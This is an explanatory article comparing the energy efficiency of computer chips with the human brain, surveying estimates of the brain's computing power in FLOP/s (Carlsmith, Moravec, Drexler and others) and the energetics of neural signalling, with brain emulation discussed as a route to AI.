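# Energy efficiency of computers and the human brain, and brain simulation as a route to AI

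## What is being compared when a chip is set against a brain?

A computer's energy efficiency is the amount of computation it performs per unit of energy. People have compared computers with the human brain on this measure for decades, because the brain handles perception, memory, learning, thinking and movement on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). A single modern AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

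The comparison also matters for brain simulation as a fallback route to AI. If nobody could work out how to write an intelligent program, people could still copy the one intelligent system they know to exist, by recording a brain's parts and running a model of them on a computer. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described the goal as copying biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it. That plan depends heavily on how much hardware and energy the copy would need.

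### Watts, joules and FLOP

A joule is a unit of energy. A watt is a rate of energy use, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses 20 joules every second, or about half a kilowatt-hour a day.

The usual unit of computation is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also counts subtraction and division. The EU's AI Act has a still broader legal definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which includes "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measure an amount of computing, while FLOP/s measures speed,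 as the number of FLOP done each second.

Dividing a computer's speed by its power gives its efficiency, and the seconds cancel:

(FLOP/s) ÷ (joules/s) = FLOP per joule

"FLOP/s per watt", the form on most data sheets, is the same quantity as "FLOP per joule". KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, led the June 2026 efficiency ranking from TOP500 (2026), which lists the world's fastest supercomputers. It achieved 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt, or 73.28 billion FLOP per joule, which is equivalent to about 14 picojoules per FLOP. A picojoule is a trillionth (10^-12) of a joule, and a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule.

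### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons, and the usual count of about 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and cited a later study that used the same method on five brains and found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although the lower count came from Lent's own group. The dispute matters little for energy comparisons, because it changes the result by less than a factor of two, while other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

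A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in its membrane maintain a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a narrow gap. There the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with experience, and synapses form and disappear. These changes, called plasticity, are how a brain learns.

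A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Many estimates treat it as the brain's counterpart of one multiply-and-add, since the synapse in effect scales an incoming signal by its weight and adds the result to a running total. This leaves out other signals that Carlsmith lists, including chemicals that spread through whole groups of neurons, direct electrical contacts between cells, and possible contributions from the non-neuronal cells called glia. Nobody knows how many of these matter for what a brain can do.

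The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. Most neurons are quiet most of the time. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second per neuron. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites higher rates in rodents, with means of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second and a range of 0.15 to 16. At 0.7 spikes per second, the whole brain would handle between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 synaptic events each second. Some authors use 12 or 15 watts for the brain's power consumption instead of 20.

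### Arithmetic units, memory and wires

An accelerator is a chip used for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or a TPU. Most of this arithmetic consists of multiply-and-adds, in which the chip multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight and adds the product to a running sum. Each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP. Thousands of arithmetic units do these operations in parallel, but the chip must first move the weights to them.

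In Nvidia's H100 accelerator, as Olin-Ammentorp describes it, 34 megabytes of registers sit beside the arithmetic units, followed by 50 megabytes of cache and, in separate packages next to the processor, 80 gigabytes of slower, denser memory. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of it sits in that outer memory and has to be moved to the arithmetic units, at up to 3.3 terabytes per second, whenever the chip needs it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. A brain keeps each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory.

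Arithmetic units also sit idle when data reaches them slowly. A chip's data sheet gives its peak performance, the rate with every unit busy. Real work runs at a lower rate, called sustained performance. An efficiency figure should be labeled as peak or sustained.

It should also name the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, and FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement, so each operation uses less energy. Neural networks work well with them. The supercomputer ranking that KAIROS leads uses 64-bit numbers, and the same hardware would have a far higher figure in FP8, so the result of a comparison with a brain depends on which figure is used.

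### The Landauer limit

Physics puts a floor under one step that ordinary computers take constantly, the erasing of a bit. Before the erasure a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 whatever was there before. Two possible states have become one, and since total disorder cannot fall, the difference has to leave the cell as heat. The least possible amount is the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

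Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this gives

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10^-21 joules,

or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. (A smaller value, 1.3 × 10^-21, appears in a 2016 estimate by Sandberg that Carlsmith quotes. It is less than half of what the formula yields.) A system on 20 watts could thus erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The limit applies to bits and says nothing directly about FLOP or synaptic events, either of which may involve the erasure of many bits.

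### Simulation, emulation and brain-inspired design

People use "brain simulation" loosely for any computer model of brain tissue. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. They took the term "emulation" from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions.

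They also put the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting point and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for any brain model, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

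*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The report treats accuracy as a separate matter, since a model can have the right kind of inner workings to count as an emulation and still be inaccurate. It uses "whole brain" only for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain.

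Emulation matters to the fallback argument because it might require less understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that builders would need a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is.

Brain-inspired design follows biology more loosely. Engineers of neuromorphic chips borrow principles from the brain, such as communicating by spikes or placing memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic, without copying any particular brain. Olin-Ammentorp reports that critics have called this "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane", a criticism the paper partly disputes. Today's trained models also draw on biology, since their units began as simplified neurons, but their weights are learned from data and their wiring isn't based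 on any brain's connectome, the map of its neurons and connections.

### A brain has no FLOP rating

A manufacturer can count the floating point operations a chip performs, but a brain doesn't literally perform any, so anyone comparing the two has to choose a conversion. Carlsmith compares the problem to a steel bridge and a builder who has only bricks. The builder can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, but the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to is ill-posed.

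Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people might mean by the number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain: enough to do the brain's tasks by any method; enough to do them by a method that resembles the brain's own; enough for a system that engineers could realistically find, by training or otherwise; or a number based on some further analogy between brains and manufactured computers. Carlsmith's own study estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the tasks, and finds values from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. At 20 watts, that would be 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* repeats an estimate of at least 10^17 FLOP/s but warns against taking the computer analogy literally. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, suspect that brains and computers may be "simply not comparable".

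In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo estimate that the brain works at 79% of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows, but this figure depends on how their model converts brain activity into bits. The model's Landauer minimum is 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication. At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10^20 bits per second at the Landauer limit. Spread over the synaptic events counted above, that is at least a million bits per event, whereas Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a synapse stores 4.7 bits. If each event counts as only a few bits, the brain's efficiency is millions of times below the limit.

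### Per operation, per task, or per copy

Claims about how many times more efficient the brain is than a computer also use different ratios to measure efficiency. Three kinds are in use, and writers often switch between them.

One comparison sets an elementary operation in the brain against an elementary operation on a chip. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's synaptic events per second by its power use of 20 watts and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey that the review draws on perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use short number formats approach or exceed that figure. This comparison depends on counting a synaptic event as one operation. If imitating a synaptic event properly took a hundred operations, the brain's figure would be a hundred times higher.

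Comparing the energy used per finished task avoids that problem, because it doesn't require counting operations. People talk at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word, and Olin-Ammentorp estimates that language models on Nvidia accelerators use less. The result still depends on which task is chosen, whether the brain's total includes the energy it uses for vision and bodily upkeep during speech, and whether the model's total includes training.

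The largest ratios come from comparing the brain's energy use with that of a computer simulating its mechanism. Stiefel and Coggan took a detailed simulation by the Swiss Blue Brain Project, which needed 270 kilowatts for 10 million neurons, and scaled it up to a human brain. They estimated that this would take 2.7 gigawatts, compared with 12 watts for a real brain. They put the brain's advantage at 9 × 10^8, although 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2 × 10^8. Since the simulation needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity, they multiplied their ratio by a further 30,000 to get 2.7 × 10^13.

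The number is informative as a measure of the energy needed to imitate tissue in that much detail on that machine. Stiefel and Coggan also use it to measure silicon's general disadvantage in producing intelligence, which requires assuming that any equally intelligent machine must do the same amount of computation as the tissue. Reversing the comparison shows the weakness of this assumption. A person who takes a minute to multiply two long numbers on paper uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, nearly 10^14 times what KAIROS uses for one FLOP, but few people would conclude that chips are more efficient than brains by that factor.

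## How much computing does the human brain do?

Nobody has measured how much computing the brain does, so every estimate is indirect. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and tried four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, applying physical limits to the brain's energy supply, and comparing how brains and computers move information. In a summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain at its tasks if it had the right software, which might be very hard to produce. Carlsmith put the chance that this would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

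Those two numbers differ by a factor of a million. They reflect one person's confidence after a series of rough calculations, and Carlsmith warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have favoured low estimates. For scale, the V100, an Nvidia accelerator that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs at most roughly 10^14 FLOP/s.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing that a model of the brain's parts would need. A neuron contains a great deal of chemistry, but it affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore stand in for the cell, whatever else it left out. The main calculation is short:

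10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count is the usual textbook range. The firing rate is lower than many neuroscientists assume (the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second), and the main argument for it is that the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Under assumptions that all understate the energy per spike, the figure rises to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90%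 of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire too rarely for recordings to detect them. If the average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The low figure of one FLOP per event assumes that a spike simply adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks also multiply, because their units' outputs can take many values, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

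The high figure of 100 allows for processes that a single addition leaves out. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell take time to close, so the spike's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and the timing of several inputs can determine whether they trigger a new spike. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like circuits, budgeted at least 40 FLOP per spike for this in 2010. Synapses are also unreliable, and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. Imitating this randomness should take little computation if it follows a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might manipulate it in more complicated ways.

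The estimate also has to include learning. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the two cells it joins, which might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, and may multiply the computation by 2 to 30. If the synapse model is otherwise simple, all of these stay under 100 FLOP per event. Nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles what the brain does, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

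A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but a simulation may have to update a neuron's state a thousand or more times per second, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. For 10^11 neurons, a simple threshold function that runs every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than is needed, so the computing required for firing falls within the same range as that for synapses.

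Carlsmith's whole range is lower because he counts FLOP only when a spike arrives at a synapse, as an event-driven simulation does. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before it included any complications. Skipping the updates between spikes is valid if nothing important changes at the synapse during that time. That is true for a fixed weight, but may not be for the chemistry of learning.

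### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids counting parts. It starts with a piece of the brain whose job a computer can do, takes the computer's cost, and multiplies by the size of the rest. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. About a million retinal ganglion cells send its output to the brain. Moravec treated each as reporting on edges or motion in its own patch of the scene, ten times per second, and knew from work on robot vision that one such detection takes about 100 calculations:

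10^6 cells × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

How far to scale this up depends on the measure used. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, weighs 4,000 to 100,000 times as much, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. These ratios put the whole-brain figure between 10^12 and 10^15. Moravec used a factor of 100,000, based on mass and volume, and arrived at 10^14.

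The retina does more than find edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Newer models are built to predict the actual spikes of ganglion cells, and they need far more computation. Carlsmith used two neural networks, one fitted to salamander cells and one to primate cells, to estimate that modeling a million ganglion cells would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The same scaling factors give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Part of this increase may come from inefficient networks, since their builders aimed for accurate predictions and had not shown that they needed networks of that size. It is also unclear how much of each network could be shared by many cells.

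Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier from 2019, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, using 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith guesses, in the middle case, that a classifier as robust and versatile as a person would need 100 times more computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the visual cortex devotes 1% of its capacity to the task. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

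Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and poor data is only part of the problem. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and nobody knows how to define what share of its work is image classification. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate's agreement with the mechanistic range is therefore weak support. The estimate does make a requirement far above 10^17 look less likely, because the classifier would then have to do only a very small part of what even 1% of the primary visual cortex does.

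Eric Drexler, an engineer, applied the same reasoning to other skills in 2019. A speech recogniser that approached human accuracy ran on about 10^9 FLOP/s. If recognising speech takes more than a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain corresponds to less than 10^12 FLOP/s. A translation system that handled one sentence per second needed 10^11 FLOP/s, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if translation takes 1% of it. Drexler concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. These estimates depend as heavily as Carlsmith's on the share of the brain assigned to each skill.

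### What the energy supply rules out

The limit method starts from the maximum number of bits that a 20-watt brain could erase under the Landauer limit, about 7 × 10^21 per second. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so unless the computer saves an input, it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore perform about 10^21 8-bit FLOP/s. The best digital multiplier designs also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which reduces the figure to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

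The figure of 7 × 10^21 is an upper limit on bit erasures, and the brain almost certainly performs far fewer. The calculation assumes that all 20 watts go into erasing bits with the least possible energy. But perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats, and signalling uses far more energy than this minimum. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT, while the Landauer limit for one bit is 0.69 kT.

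The number is a ceiling on FLOP/s only with an extra premise, because a computation can be hard without erasing much information. For example, the product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so going from the product to its factors loses no information and in principle requires no erasure. Yet factoring one 240-digit number took about 900 years of processor time. More generally, a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to run backwards, with modestly more time and memory. If the brain worked this way, its energy supply would put no simple cap on the FLOP/s needed to imitate it.

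Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain uses reversible computing. Reversible computing requires parts that waste almost no energy, and the brain is warm, noisy and dependent on the diffusion of molecules, which is irreversible. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, based his argument on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do as much computing as one FLOP. That gives a ceiling of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument is more persuasive than the one from the Landauer limit, but it depends on a judgement about biology rather than a law of physics.

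### Comparing communication

Carlsmith treats the communication method only briefly. Computing units are of little use if data can't reach them, so a well-designed system should have computing and communication capacity in proportion. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain communicates no faster than a V100, perhaps it computes no faster either, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

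AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reached a higher figure by a similar method in *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The group treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as the lines between them, and counted each synaptic event as one step along a line. This gave between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 steps per second. Across eight supercomputers that the group examined, the median ratio was about 500 FLOP/s for each step per second in a standard graph search. Applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio applies to brains, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since engineers have changed the balance between arithmetic and communication from one generation of chips to the next.

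### Enough to match the brain

Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, not how much the brain itself does. He uses "task" to mean producing suitable outputs from given inputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The definition does not include consciousness or the identity of a particular person, and the computer does not have to work the way a brain does. Reproducing the brain's internal processes in finer biological detail could take far more computing.

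The computing power that would be enough to imitate a device can far exceed what the device itself delivers. The V100 chip, for example, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know its design might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that imitating the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That could well be enough, but it is 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip delivers. Estimates of the brain's computing power based on counting synapses may be too high for the same reason.

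The brain shows signs of this kind of slack. Neurons are noisy, and large groups of them seem to represent the same thing, possibly because no single cell could do so reliably. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the recorded activity varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program on reliable hardware might be able to replace such a group with a few variables. Evolution was also limited to slow parts that grow from a small genome, and it could not redesign the brain from scratch. For these reasons, Carlsmith thinks the case for needing less computing than the mechanistic range is stronger than the case for needing more.

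The mechanistic method can also underestimate the computing needed. If models at this level of detail leave out something essential, they won't match a brain however many FLOP/s are used to run them. Neuroscientists can't yet test whether the models are detailed enough to reproduce a whole human brain, or even the brains of much simpler animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

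### Computation in dendrites

The best evidence for a much larger number comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites have voltage-sensitive channels and can produce their own spikes, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body to be added up. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. A branch might therefore do a small computation itself, responding strongly to several inputs that arrive close together and only weakly to the same inputs spread apart.

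In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a neuron by how large an artificial network was needed to imitate it. They fed random patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They then trained networks of various sizes to predict the voltage at the cell body and the timing of spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and was very accurate at telling moments with a spike from moments without one. When the team removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the complexity came mainly from those receptors.

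The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-adds for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

There are several reasons to doubt that the brain's abilities depend on so much computing. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might do as well, and released their data so that others could look for one. Their network also had to reproduce voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on that precision. The size of a predictor is also a poor measure of the usefulness of what it predicts. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasts it. Energy supply is another reason for doubt. If a 20-watt brain performed 2 × 10^21 operations per second, each would have about 10^-20 joules available,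 enough to erase three bits at the Landauer limit. A single spike in the brain uses billions of times more energy than that.

Other results favour simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82% for a single layer. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that because dendrites form a tree, the number of places where signals can combine nonlinearly can't exceed the number of inputs. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear step takes 10, one update of a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP without dendrites. With ten dendritic branches that each process 100 inputs before passing on a result, it takes 1,120. Even with the largest possible number of branches, an update would take only about 11 times as many FLOP as it would without dendrites.

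Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It compares the computation needed to update everything at every moment, whereas the 10^13 to 10^17 range counts only the moments when spikes arrive. If a program had to recompute 100 or 1,000 dendritic steps every millisecond, the computation required could grow by a similar factor. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that would normally take a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

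### Glia and slow chemistry

Spikes and synapses are only part of the brain's signalling. In zebrafish, cells called astrocytes keep track of failed attempts to move and make the fish change its behaviour. Astrocytes are a type of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which were long thought to provide only support. Neurons also release peptides and gases that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond.

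Carlsmith accepts that these signals matter. The objection succeeds only if they would add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning, and the evidence mostly suggests they wouldn't. There is about one glial cell per neuron (the older figure of ten to one was wrong), so if each took as much computing to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% of the energy that a neuron does, which would be odd if glia did most of the brain's computing. Peptides are slow and imprecise. A nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release a single packet of them, which then drifts to many cells at once. Slow chemical processes can be very hard to understand and still take little computing to simulate, because a program rarely has to update them.

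The reply is weaker for processes that are fast, or that interact closely with fast ones. Electrical synapses join some neurons and let current flow between them in a fraction of a millisecond. A simulation may have to update these synapses at every time step, so they could need as much computing as chemical synapses even if they were a thousand times rarer. A single human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warned that the usual division into fast and slow processes partly reflects what laboratories can measure. In a living brain, these processes affect one another continuously, and a model that had to update all of them as often as the fastest would need much more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

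### Memory and bandwidth

All the estimates assume enough memory and data connections to support the arithmetic. Ten V100s have a combined peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic weights at one byte each would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, because each has only about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory. Fetching one weight for every synaptic event would mean moving 10^13 to 10^15 bytes per second, which is 10 to 1,000 times what one V100 can manage. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, the weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than the available memory, so the program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every time step.

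Carlsmith argues that it makes sense to estimate the arithmetic separately because it has to happen whatever the memory system looks like. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can infer from 10^15 FLOP/s alone that a particular machine could match a brain. The memory figure is also uncertain, since a system with the same abilities might not need one stored number per synapse.

### Estimates by other authors

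Most other estimates also multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989, Nick Bostrom in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999. In 2005, Kurzweil made another estimate by scaling up from simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region important for movement. Moravec and Kurzweil used their estimates to forecast when machines would match people.

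| Author | Year | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Retina, scaled up by mass and volume | 10^14 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Synapses × 10 impulses per second | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Synapses × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Hearing and cerebellum, scaled up | 10^14 to 10^15 |
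| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | Synapses, learning and firing, as a lower bound | 6 × 10^16 |
| Drexler | 2019 | AI systems for narrow tasks, scaled up | 10^15 or less |
| AI Impacts | undated | Communication, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Synaptic events × 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |

The estimates in the table are not all for the same kind of operation, so small differences between them mean little. Those based on synapses also share their main assumption, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Much of the difference between the synapse-based estimates comes from the assumed firing rate. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second with one spike per second lowers his 1999 figure to 10^14, and replacing Bostrom's 100 signals per second with one lowers his to about 2.5 × 10^15.

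AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, but it did not consider some of them credible and had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Counting smaller parts of the brain can produce very high estimates. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and reached 10^21. More recent data on synapses and spikes have not changed the central estimates much. For example, combining the firing rate in Olin-Ammentorp's 2025 review with Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per event gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

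## How does the brain run on 20 watts?

The brain uses much of its energy to move ions. A resting neuron contains little sodium and much potassium, while the fluid around it has the reverse. When a neuron fires or receives a signal, channels open and sodium rushes in. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* explains that the spike itself uses no ATP. The cell uses ATP afterwards, when a pump in its membrane spends one ATP for every three sodium ions it pushes out and two potassium ions it brings back. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy a signal uses by counting the sodium ions that enter the cell.

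### Where the energy goes

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how rodents use energy for signalling in grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They predicted that spikes take 47% of this energy, and that the currents those spikes set off in receiving neurons take 34%. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes 13%, and recycling glutamate, the main chemical transmitter, takes 3%.

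*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) scaled these figures up to the human cortex. A human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synaptic contacts and has about 10 centimetres of axon within the grey matter, so each spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times as much energy as a spike in a rat neuron. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of this energy and the axon for 33%. The rest goes to the dendrites, the cell body and the handling of neurotransmitter.

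Lennie then worked down from the cortex's whole supply. Brain scans of glucose use imply 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute. Drugs that block the sodium pump cut the brain's energy use by about half, which leaves 1.7 × 10^21 for pumping. Resting voltages in neurons and glia need 1.3 × 10^21 of that, and the remaining 3.9 × 10^20 is available for spikes. Pumping out the ions from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP, so the average rate that the cortex can sustain is

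3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 seconds × 1.9 × 10^10 neurons × 2.2 × 10^9 ATP) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

In this budget, spikes use only 13% of the cortex's energy, and maintaining resting voltages uses 38%. Nearly all the rest goes to work unrelated to signalling, such as transport inside cells and general upkeep.

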